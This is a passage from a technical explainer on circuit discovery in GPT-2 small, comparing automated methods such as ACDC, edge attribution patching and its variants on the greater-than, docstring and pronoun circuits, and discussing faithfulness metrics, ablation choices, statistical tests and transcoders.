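The most striking result in the table is ACDC's score of 0.461 on greater-than when the search uses probability difference instead of KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues caution against task measures such as probability difference because a search can over-optimize them and produce a circuit that outperforms the full model, as happened in one of the pronoun searches.

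Conmy and colleagues tried to fix this on IOI by searching for a circuit that matched the model's score rather than maximised it, but found the method unstable. During one run, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Whenever it was above the model's value, ACDC discarded components it would otherwise have kept, so the result depended even more on the order in which it tested them.

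The successful 68-edge run also used probability difference. The two results are compatible because the area covers all thresholds and the 68 edges come from one. If a run found 26% of the right edges and no wrong ones, but no other threshold added anything useful, the worst-case steps would give an area of only 0.26. A score below 0.5 therefore means that good results were hard to get across the range, not that ACDC did worse than guessing at every threshold. The other two methods had no such trouble with the same measure.

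### An imperfect answer key

These scores use the hand-made circuits as ground truth, which makes the test partly circular. Researchers found those circuits by patching, using much the same prompts and the same kind of ablation as ACDC. If patching misses a component, both the researchers and ACDC will probably miss it, and their shared mistake will count as agreement. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

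For both tasks, someone also had to turn a prose description of the circuit into a list of edges. For greater-than, Conmy and colleagues had to choose which edges into the heads' queries to count. If some of the edges they counted do nothing, ACDC loses points for correctly leaving them out, which could explain part of the gap between 0.853 and a perfect score. Heimersheim, an author of both the docstring study and the ACDC paper, specified the docstring edges, so the 0.982 shows that ACDC agrees closely with his reading of the circuit.

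Two other tests avoid this problem. The first uses tiny transformers that a compiler called tracr builds from a program, so the true circuit is known in advance. One model computes the proportion of x's in a list, and the other reverses a list. When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly, with areas of 1.000. When it used activations from corrupted inputs instead, the areas fell to 0.679 and 0.200.

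Zero ablation lowered the scores on the language tasks, from 0.982 to 0.906 for docstring completion and from 0.853 to 0.701 for greater-than. The right kind of ablation therefore depends on the model and task, and a researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to guide the choice.

The second test checks whether a search will find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues shuffled parts of a trained model's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then searched the damaged model for a subgraph that behaved like the original model, which a trustworthy method should fail to find. On induction, all the methods did much worse on the damaged model than on the intact one. But the two older methods still made some progress when they replaced activations with zeros, and subnetwork probing made a little progress even with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues take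 this as a sign that the older methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that aren't there.

Automatic search can also miss components that work against the behaviour. In IOI, ACDC never recovered the negative name movers when it used logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. The docstring model also has heads that seem to make the right answer less likely, so a search there could miss them too.

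### Why ACDC finds half of an OR gate

Backup components cause a more basic difficulty, which Conmy and colleagues demonstrate with a one-layer toy transformer. Two heads write *x* and *y* to the residual stream, and an MLP computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. The output is 1 if either head writes 1 and 0 if both write 0, so this is an OR gate. On the test prompt, both heads write 1.

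ACDC first replaces *x* with 0. The output is still 1 because *y* is enough, so ACDC permanently removes the edge from the first head. It then replaces *y* with 0. Both inputs are now 0, so the output drops to 0 and ACDC keeps the second edge.

Subnetwork probing also kept only one of the two heads, along with some unnecessary parts. Head importance scoring kept neither. When both heads write 1, a small change in either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and both heads look useless.

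Conmy and colleagues say that the toy case has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which of them would help with real language models. The weakness matters particularly for the greater-than circuit because Hanna and colleagues also searched by noising alone. A backup route could therefore be missing from both the hand-made circuit and ACDC's, and the ROC score would not reveal the omission.

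### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC's edge-by-edge testing is impractical for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these experiments with an estimate. In their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), the score of an edge is

score = (*a*_corrupted − *a*_clean) · ∂*M*/∂*a*

Here *a* is the value that passes along the edge and *M* is the task measure. The first factor is how much patching would change *a*. The second is the gradient in the clean run, which gives the change in *M* per unit change in *a*. If patching would lower *a* by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, EAP predicts that *M* will fall by 0.6.

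EAP scores every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together. It then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many of the top edges as the researcher chooses.

EAP can't use KL divergence, the measure that worked best for ACDC. The divergence between the model and an unpatched copy of itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used the task measures instead.

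According to Atkinson and Prakash, EAP recovered the published circuits for greater-than, docstring and IOI better than ACDC did. They add that EAP's scores poorly approximated the effects of patching, and that running EAP and then ACDC gave better results still. These findings can all be true, because EAP can recover a circuit by ranking the important edges above the rest, even if it gets the size of each effect wrong. ACDC can then test the edges that remain. As before, the comparison is limited by its use of hand-made circuits as the ground truth.

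A straight-line estimate fails when a patch's effect isn't close to linear, as with the OR gate. Another example is a probability-based measure, such as the one for greater-than. Once nearly all the probability is on valid years, small changes barely affect the measure, but a large change would affect it substantially.

EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, addresses this with integrated gradients. It moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, computes the gradient at each step and uses the average in place of the single gradient. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes the aim as making the resulting circuits more faithful.

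Averaging the gradient over steps keeps both heads of an OR gate in the circuit, whereas ACDC would keep one and EAP neither. Suppose both heads' outputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each head is 1 until the halfway point, where the gate's output reaches 1 and stops rising, and 0 after that. The average is ½, so each head gets a score of ½ in size. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable, because its slope is zero at the clean prompt but not at the steps away from it.

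Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with EAP and two versions of EAP-IG in GPT-2 small on two of the three tasks, greater-than and gendered pronouns. They ranked the attention heads with each method and patched them in order, from highest-ranked to lowest. On greater-than, all the methods gave similar curves. On pronouns, EAP-IG needed fewer heads than their own method. The comparison covers only attention heads, not the MLPs that carry out the greater-than comparison.

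Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning instead learns the circuit. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the clean value, 0 means the corrupted value, and anything between is a mixture. Training adjusts all the numbers together, so the result does not depend on the order of testing. Training rewards circuits that match the full model and have few edges, and the method then rounds each number to 0 or 1. The reward for small circuits should still lead the method to drop one input of an OR gate, since the other input is enough.

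The pronoun task has only two likely answers, so it may not distinguish these methods well. A method could perform well on it and still perform poorly on a task that has many possible answers.

### Running the same search twice

A search that recovers a known circuit might return a different one with new prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reported that EAP-IG finds substantially different circuits on a new sample of prompts from the same source. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) looks for the cause and proposes a correction.

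They trace part of the problem to the averaging step in EAP-IG. It multiplies the *total* change in an edge's value by the average gradient, as if the value changed at a constant rate. In a real network, the value may hardly move while the gradient is large and then jump while the gradient is zero. Their method, CEAP, pairs each gradient with the change that happens during that step:

- EAP-IG: (total change in *a*) × (average gradient)
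- CEAP: sum over steps of (change in *a* during the step) × (gradient at the step)

Wu and colleagues prove that the first formula can rank two edges in the wrong order. This version of their counterexample has three steps:

| Edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | EAP-IG score | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | change 1, gradient 1 | change 3, gradient 0 | change 1, gradient 1 | 5 × ⅔ = 3.3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
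| B | change 3, gradient ⅓ | change 3, gradient ⅓ | change 3, gradient ⅓ | 9 × ⅓ = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Edge B matters more, but EAP-IG ranks edge A first. CEAP's scores equal the true effects. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the effects of different edges simply add up. Effects in a whole transformer don't simply add up, so the proof supports the method but does not guarantee correct rankings there.

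The stability test used about 10,000 prompts for each of three tasks: greater-than, IOI and subject–verb agreement. The search ran on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from each set, and the four resulting circuits were then compared in pairs. Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of only 80/120, or 0.67.

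They repeated this in two sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of Pythia, another family of language models. Across these tests, including greater-than, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. A method that returned the same edges for every task would have perfect overlap, so Wu and colleagues also checked how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. CEAP's better scoring removed some of the variation between runs, but its circuits reproduced the behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's, with no consistent advantage.

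Greater-than circuits can also differ from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues find a circuit for each prompt separately and group the prompts by the tens digit of the start year. The circuits for tens digits 1 to 9 blend into each other, and even two prompts in the same group may have rather different circuits. In subject–verb agreement, by contrast, the circuits form distinct clusters according to sentence type.

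This gradual change is plausible because Hanna and colleagues found that different neurons in MLP 10 respond to different ranges of start years, so the edges that matter could shift as the year changes. The corrupted prompt may also contribute, because replacing the last two digits with 01 changes a late year more than an early one. In either case, a search over 1,000 prompts returns an average, which can be stable from one sample to the next even if it doesn't describe any individual prompt very well.

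Circuits found from single prompts can differ greatly, as they did for two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the right verb form was more probable than the wrong one by 0.12 in the full model and by 0.07 in the prompt's own circuit. With the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form was more probable by 0.22. Wu and colleagues chose this pair to show that such failures can happen, so it does not indicate how common they are.

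### Ranking parts without corrupted prompts

All the searches so far depend on corrupted prompts, which determine what the searches can find, as with heads 0.2 and 0.4. Zhang and colleagues propose a paraphrase-based ranking that does not depend on corrupted prompts and is meant to be more consistent.

They tested its stability on IOI, where they could compare the ranking with Wang and colleagues' 26 heads. They measured average precision, which is 1 if all 26 heads come first and about 0.18 for a random order. With five paraphrases per prompt, it averaged 0.66 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 when the number of paraphrases varied from 2 to 15.

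The ranking is therefore stable, but it matches the known circuit less closely than rankings from corrupted prompts do. In the main comparison it scored 0.69, against 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP and its variants. The methods did equally well at the top, where each method's first 10 heads were all among the 26 known ones. The new method did worse further down, where it missed many induction and duplicate token heads. These numbers don't show how much the new method's greater-than or pronoun rankings would change between runs.

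On the greater-than task, the new method performed about as well as EAP-IG when the numbers in the prompts were years, but worse when the prompts gave a price range. It also performed worse than EAP-IG on the pronoun task.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for heads that specialise in comparing numbers, and identified 9.1 and 10.7. Head 9.1 has the largest direct effect in Hanna and colleagues' circuit. Head 10.7 isn't in that circuit, but is one of the negative name movers in IOI. The two heads together raised the logit difference by 0.32 for years and 0.40 for prices, and lowered it by 0.50 on IOI, as one would expect if 10.7 keeps its usual role there. A search for specialised heads need not find the same heads as a search for a circuit, since a head such as 8.11 can be necessary for greater-than while also serving other tasks. But 10.7's effect on the comparison remains unexplained, and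 neither the original patching nor ACDC's 68 edges had revealed it.

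## How much of each behaviour the circuits explain

Finding the same edges twice does not show how much of a behaviour they produce. To measure that, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see what remains. Each of the three original studies has a headline score of this kind, and Heimersheim and Janiak also tested a larger set of heads:

| Circuit | Measure | Full model | Circuit alone | Share kept |
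|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | probability difference | 81.7% | 72.7% | 89% |
| Docstring, eight heads | accuracy | 56% | 42% | 75% |
| Docstring, eleven heads | accuracy | 56% | 58% | 104% |
| Gendered pronouns | a form of logit difference | – | – | 65% |

Hanna and colleagues report 89.5% for the greater-than circuit, although the ratio of their two averages is 89.0%. The difference is too small to matter, though rounding can't explain it.

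The shares in the last column are not directly comparable, because they come from different measures and ablations, and a score of zero means something different in each case. The much higher share for greater-than than for pronouns therefore does not establish that the greater-than circuit explains more of its behaviour.

### What a useless circuit would score

The docstring model chooses among six names, so random guessing is right 17% of the time. The eight heads recover 25 of the model's 39 percentage points above chance, or 64% rather than 75%. Heimersheim and Janiak give a lower figure, saying that their circuit recovers up to half of the model's performance.

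*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a formula that includes such a floor:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the average score on the task, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A useless circuit gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

For greater-than, the floor is probably below zero. With every component ablated, the model behaves as if the war had begun in 1701, so it gives more probability to end years from 02 to about 20, which are wrong for most start years. Hanna and colleagues don't report this score, but they reversed their ablation, giving the circuit the 01 prompts and the rest of the model the normal ones. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so invalid years now got more probability than valid ones. If we use this figure as a stand-in for the floor, the circuit recovers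 109.3 of 118.3 points, or 92%.

The floor also depends on the kind of ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they replaced them with activations from a corrupted prompt, accuracy was 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model gave that sport instead.

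The pronoun score may also lack a fixed baseline. "That person" may itself favour one pronoun, so an empty circuit's average could depend on the mix of names. Conmy and colleagues give no whole-circuit score for their later pronoun run, so there is no second measurement to compare with the hackathon's 65%.

### One docstring circuit, several scores

Conmy and colleagues scored two versions of the hand-made docstring circuit and three circuits found by ACDC. They used the mean logit difference and the KL divergence from the full model:

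| Circuit | Edges | Mean logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Eight heads, all connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| Hand-made list of edges | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC, searching by logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The eight heads look respectable by accuracy but poor by logit difference, which is negative on average. The two results are compatible. The logit difference is positive only when the right name beats every other candidate, and the eight heads fail on 58% of prompts, so a negative average is unsurprising. Accuracy counts all misses equally, whereas the logit difference also reflects how far the right name falls behind.

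Dividing −0.62 by 0.48 gives −129%, which is meaningless as a share. The measure compares one right name with the *best* of several wrong ones, so even random scores would usually give a negative result. To compute a share, we would need the empty circuit's score, which Conmy and colleagues don't list. The eight heads would recover 56% and the 37 edges 16% if the empty circuit scored −2, but 75% and 54% if it scored −4.

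The drop from −0.62 to −1.6 shows that the list of heads is better supported than the account of how they connect. The first version keeps all the connections of the eight heads, and the second keeps only those that Heimersheim and Janiak thought most important. Removing the others lowers the logit difference by about one, which cuts the odds of the right name against its strongest rival by a factor of about 2.7. The second version also lacks heads 0.2 and 0.4, but that should hardly matter on these prompts.

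ACDC's 98-edge circuit beats the eight heads on both measures with 79% fewer edges. It contains the main heads from the hand-made circuit, including head 1.2, but its extra edges are still unexplained.

The greater-than circuit keeps much more of its performance after the same conversion into edges. On 100 prompts, the 262-edge version had a probability difference of 72%, or 86% of the full model's 84%. Hanna and colleagues also tested their extended circuit, which runs from the input to the output, and got 71.5%, or 88% of the model's 81.7%. Both results are close to the headline 89%, but all three use the same measure and the same kind of corrupted prompt.

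### Choices that move a score

Miller and colleagues compared how seven earlier studies patched their models and found no two alike. They then varied the test for the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%:

| Choice | Change | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of ablation | from whole heads to edges | substantially higher |
| Replacement value | from averages to a corrupted prompt | lower |
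| Token positions | from the circuit's own positions to all positions | lower |
| Prompts behind the average | from few to many | higher |
| Order of the names | from "Mary and John … John" to "John and Mary … John" | higher |
| Order of averaging | from the ratio of averages to the average of ratios | substantially higher |

The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit uses edges at specific token positions, and its median score was well over 100%.

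Miller and colleagues found that the docstring circuit's scores were similarly sensitive to the test method. An edge-level test gave much better results with average activations than with activations from a corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit more if they had run the test with average activations, and much less if they had used the corrupted prompt. Scores also fell sharply when each head was kept only at the positions named in the original study, which suggests that the heads also contribute at positions the explanation leaves out.

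Circuits probably score higher with average activations than with activations from a corrupted prompt, because averaging blurs many names together, while a corrupted prompt supplies particular wrong names that compete with the right one. Both methods preserve the information that the prompts share, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats a score under resample ablation as an upper bound on what a circuit could do by itself.

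The order of averaging sounds like a technicality, but it can change a score completely. Take three invented prompts:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |

The average logit difference falls from 2.7 in the full model to 2.33 in the circuit, so the circuit keeps 86% of it. But averaging the shares kept on each of the three prompts gives 383%, because the full model's logit difference on the third prompt is close to zero and dividing by it produces a very large share. In the IOI data, Miller and colleagues found single prompts with shares in the tens of thousands of percent. The shares for the middle half of the prompts could still span 50 percentage points.

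Shares for single prompts would be especially unreliable for docstrings, where the model's average is only 0.48 and many individual values are negative. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes GPT-2 small among its models, still computes faithfulness for each pair of prompts, averages the results, and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

Researchers also choose the direction of the test. They can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and insert the circuit's saved clean outputs. The second test is easier to pass because the saved outputs already reflect everything upstream. In the docstring model, the saved outputs of heads 3.0 and 3.6 already contain the copied answer, so inserting those two alone might restore much of the behaviour. Miller and colleagues list the docstring study under the second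 kind of test in their overview but describe the first kind in their appendix. Heimersheim and Janiak say they patched all the *other* heads, which is the first, harder test.

### The ablation helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues think some of these choices have a right answer. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should test it by ablating edges, and if they specify token positions, the test should also be specific to those positions. But the choice of replacement value depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain.

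One example is the tracr model that computes the proportion of x's in a list. One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so it gives a different circuit that includes the edge, and each circuit is correct for a slightly different task.

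This also changes how we should read ACDC's poor scores of 0.679 and 0.200 on the two tracr models. Conmy and colleagues searched with corrupted inputs but used an answer key that was correct for zero ablation. Miller and colleagues replaced it with one for resample ablation and made all the methods work on edges. ACDC and the two older search methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to the 2023 circuits. The 89% figure for greater-than measures how well the circuit picks valid years, given that the model is already about to name a year in the right century.

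### Circuits that outperform the model

Several versions of the three circuits do better at their task than the model they come from. Mathwin and Corlouer found such a circuit for pronouns. ACDC's 258-edge docstring circuit has a mean logit difference of 0.58, compared with the model's 0.48. The greater-than circuit has a lower probability difference than the model but a higher cutoff sharpness (8.0% compared with 6.0%). The sharpness rises to 10.5% in the version that starts at the input.

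Some model components lower the right answer's logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out scores higher. A circuit can also score near 100% because the effects of the components it omits cancel out. Suppose that head A raises the logit difference by 3, head B raises it by 1 and head N lowers it by 1, so the full model scores 3. A circuit of A and B scores 4, or 133% of the full model's score. A alone scores 3, or 100%, even though it leaves out B and N.

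In an explanation, a score of 133% is the same kind of error as 67%, because the circuit predicts answers that the model doesn't give. The docstring model is wrong on 44% of its prompts, and a faithful circuit should be wrong on the same ones. Comparing accuracy doesn't test this. On a set of 50 prompts, the model's 56% would be 28 right answers and the eleven heads' 58% would be 29, but as few as seven of the prompts answered correctly could be the same.

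The problem is visible in KL divergence. The 258-edge docstring circuit has a higher logit difference than the full model, but its KL divergence of 0.33 shows that its predictions still differ from the model's. ACDC searched by KL divergence in that run, so a circuit can outperform the model even when the search doesn't aim at task performance. The excess can be very large. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues found small circuits with logit differences over 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

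MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit search, measures the two goals separately. It scores circuits of many sizes and plots their faithfulness as a curve. CPR is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. If a method's circuits all score 1.3, its CPR is 1.3 and its CMD is 0.3. If they all score 0.9, its CPR is worse, at 0.9, but its CMD is better, at 0.1.

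CPR and CMD also use different edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes selecting the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR, which favours parts that help, and those with the largest effects in either direction for CMD, so harmful parts can enter the circuit too. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) caps faithfulness at one, so a circuit is neither rewarded nor penalised for exceeding the model. Without that penalty, the capped score is a weaker check on an explanation than CMD.

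### Statistical tests

A percentage doesn't say how good a circuit has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set out three properties of an ideal circuit and tested six published circuits for them:

| Test | What an ideal circuit would do | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | beat the full model on about half of the prompts and lose on the others | fails | fails |
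| Independence | leave behind a model whose scores have no relation to the full model's | fails | fails |
| Minimality | contain no unnecessary edges | fails | passes |

The two tracr circuits passed all three tests, and a circuit for induction in a two-layer model passed the last two. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three tests.

These standards are strict, and circuits can fail them for different reasons. A circuit passes the equivalence test if it outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts, regardless of the size of each difference. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt therefore fails, even though one whose scores are often far above or below the model's can pass. The greater-than circuit falls short of the model by about 9 to 12 points on average, so it is likely to fail even if it tracks the model closely.

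The independence test may be unfair to greater-than for another reason. With the circuit ablated, the model mostly favours early end years, which are valid if the start year is 1705 but invalid if it is 1790. The ablated model's score therefore depends on the start year even if the model has no information about that year. The full model's score probably varies with the start year too, since 1798 leaves only one valid ending. The two scores could then be related just because both depend on the start year in the prompt.

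Shi and colleagues tested minimality by comparing each edge in the circuit with irrelevant edges. They added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new edges at a time and recorded the change. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing most of the random edges. In the greater-than circuit, they could remove about half of the edges without loss of faithfulness.

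They used Conmy and colleagues' set-up, in which the circuit has 262 edges, so about 130 of them contribute little. This fits ACDC's result, since all 68 of its edges are among the 262. Some of the extra edges may be there because Conmy and colleagues, when translating the circuit into edges, connected every MLP in a group to the others. Hanna and colleagues' account of the heads and MLPs could be right even if half of the edges are unnecessary.

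The docstring circuit passes partly because the random edges had almost no effect in such a small model, so nearly any edge with some effect has a larger one. Shi and colleagues could still remove a few docstring edges without loss.

They also ran more lenient tests against random circuits:

- **Faithfulness:** the greater-than circuit was more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. The docstring circuit beat random ones with up to 30%.
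- **Damage, compared with edges outside the circuit:** removing either circuit did more harm than removing random edges from the rest of the model.
- **Damage, compared with edges from the whole model:** removing the greater-than circuit did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing the docstring circuit did not.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits are "far from being random subnetworks". Hanna and colleagues had earlier made a simpler comparison, between their circuit and others of similar size and location. Circuits that shared no heads or no MLPs with theirs performed very poorly, and performance improved with each shared component. Comparison with random circuits rules out chance, but it doesn't separate good circuits from mediocre ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat all 100 random edge sets of the same size.

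### What happens without the circuit

Hanna and colleagues take the fall to −36.6% as evidence that their circuit is necessary. However, when Shi and colleagues used activations from corrupted prompts for greater-than and IOI, corrupting the circuit alone did more damage than corrupting the entire model. This didn't happen when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. The fall to −36.6% shows that the corrupted circuit can push the model towards wrong years, but the size of the fall doesn't measure how much the model needs the circuit.

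*Slaying the Hydra* points out that faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit *can* support, but the intact model may depend on the circuit much less because backup components would compensate for its loss. Testing a circuit by removing it can also mislead, since removing general-purpose components may damage many tasks at once. This seems a real possibility for GPT-2 small's early MLPs, which appear in both the greater-than and pronoun circuits.

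A low score for the rest of the model doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. *Query Circuits* (2025) found cases in which both a circuit and everything outside it scored poorly, because neither contained all the connections the model needed. The docstring circuit may be a partial example, because its 37 edges include connections that matter but are far from enough to reproduce the model.

### The worst prompts

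A circuit can match the full model well on average but fail badly on particular prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. The docstring and IOI circuits diverged from the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. The greater-than circuit had no significant failures of this kind.

This doesn't contradict the greater-than circuit's failure on all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on most prompts will fail an equivalence test without doing far worse on any single prompt. The docstring result agrees with Miller and colleagues, who found that the circuit's probability for the right answer varied widely from prompt to prompt.

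A circuit's consistency within a task does not show how well it performs on differently worded prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines performance on such prompts for indirect object identification (IOI).

### Higher scores from larger circuits

Automatic methods have since found greater-than circuits with higher scores than the original. *EAP-GP* (2025) compares a new attribution method with EAP and EAP-IG, using faithfulness normalised in much the way described above:

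| Model | Edges removed | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 97.80% | 95.98% | 100.00% | 99.53% |
| GPT-2 medium | 97.19% | 97.64% | 92.85% | 99.19% |

Removing 97.8% of GPT-2 small's edges still leaves about 700, more than two and a half times as many as in the hand-made circuit. The larger circuit raises the figure from about 89% to almost 100%, but it is harder to explain. Although researchers can run the test without understanding these edges, an algorithm for greater-than would have to account for them.

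The ranking of the methods is not settled. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), EAP-IG does better than EAP-GP on greater-than across a range of circuit sizes. Its lead is small in the standard model (0.10) and large in a model trained to resist adversarial inputs (0.56).

That study also checked whether the way of choosing edges affects the result. Taking the *k* highest-scoring edges can produce a disconnected graph, in which an important edge has no route to the output and contributes nothing. Building connected circuits instead improved both methods' scores but hardly changed EAP-IG's lead on greater-than, which became 0.13 and 0.54. So the way a circuit is assembled can lower its score, even if the search ranked the edges well.

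A good score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that explains the behaviour, either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness as two different circuits being equally faithful on the same task. Greater-than is a mild case, since the 262-edge circuit and a reduced version half its size are about equally faithful. Two equally faithful circuits that barely overlap would be a more serious problem for the claim that particular heads carry out the algorithm.

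*MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small and scales KL divergence so that the empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. A common scale like this would help compare the three circuits from 2023. We have KL divergences of 0.078 for the greater-than graph and 1.1 for the docstring edges, but no figure for the pronoun circuit and no empty-circuit value for the other two.

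### The case for partial circuits

A circuit can leave much of a behaviour unexplained and still show the main route that information takes. Conmy and colleagues describe the pronoun circuit as the most important pathway through the model. Miller and colleagues accept a similar defence of the circuit for athletes' sports, because the researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, and a low score for the whole circuit does not refute where they located it.

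This is a fair defence of claims about where information travels. Patching single heads in the otherwise intact docstring model gives good evidence that head 1.4 passes on a name, however well the eight heads perform together. The defence is weaker for the claim that a route is the *main* one, because that depends on what the unexplained part of the model does. For pronouns, the other 35% might come from small contributions all over the model, or from a second route that takes the gender directly from the name, bypassing "is".

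In the docstring model, the eight heads that come closest to carrying out name matching reach 42% accuracy. Adding head 1.0 raises this to 48%, and adding 0.1 and 2.3 as well raises it to 58%, which matches the full model. But Heimersheim and Janiak did not work out what 1.0 and 0.1 contribute, and 2.3 does not single out the right name. The algorithm therefore explains only some of the eleven heads, and 42% is still the fair figure for name matching.

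Even a perfect score would show only that the circuit contains the right parts. The IOI circuit would score the same whether its early heads passed on a name or a position. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method that Miller and colleagues describe, tests whether each part represents what the explanation claims. It replaces a part's output with its output on a different prompt that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

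The proposed explanation for greater-than is that heads in layers 5 to 9 pass on the last two digits of the start year. This could be tested by running the sentence about the war of 1732 with these heads' outputs replaced by their outputs on a sentence about a siege that began in 1632. If the explanation is right, the model's preference for endings above 32 should stay the same. If the preference weakened, the heads would also be passing on something about the century or the event.

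## What finer units than heads and MLP layers show

Hanna and colleagues had to look inside MLP 10 to explain how it makes later years more likely, and they found the comparison spread over many neurons. Researchers have since looked for clearer units by training either a substitute for the MLP or whole models with very few connections.

### Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate one MLP. It receives the same input and tries to produce the same output, but it has a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers call these units features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for GPT-2 small. For an MLP input *x*, a transcoder computes

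*z*(*x*) = ReLU(W_enc · *x* + *b*_enc)

TC(*x*) = W_dec · *z*(*x*) + *b*_dec

Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature. W_enc holds the features' input weights, W_dec holds the vector that each feature adds to the output, and the two *b* terms are constants. Training minimises

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ · Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(*x*)

The first term penalises a poor imitation and the second penalises feature activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse. Dunefsky and colleagues used 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons in the MLP, and trained on 60 million tokens.

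The more common tool, a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds a set of activations from sparse features. It can show what an MLP's output contains, but not how the MLP got there from its input. A transcoder feature has input weights on one side of the MLP and an output vector on the other, so a researcher can follow a chain of features through several layers. The contribution of feature *i* to a feature *j* in a later layer is

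*z*ᵢ(*x*) · (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

where *d*ᵢ is the vector that *i* writes and *e*ⱼ is the list of weights with which *j* reads. The second factor is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.4 and feature *i* has an activation of 5, then *i* adds 2 to the input of *j*. When the route runs through an attention head, the method also applies the head's value and output matrices and multiplies by its attention weight. It takes that weight as given, so it can't explain why the head attends where it does.

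Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by working out what a feature responds to without seeing any of the text that activates it. For one feature in layer 8, the chains led back to surnames, years, an open parenthesis and a semicolon. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the activating text confirmed this.

Transcoders imitate MLPs imperfectly. Replacing all twelve MLPs in GPT-2 small with transcoders raised the average loss on ordinary text from 3.59 to 4.23, which is equivalent to roughly halving the probability the model gives the actual next token.

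### Year features in MLP 10

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced a single greater-than prompt. The most important routes ran through features in MLP 10, which received their input from earlier layers through head 9.1. This agrees with the original patching results.

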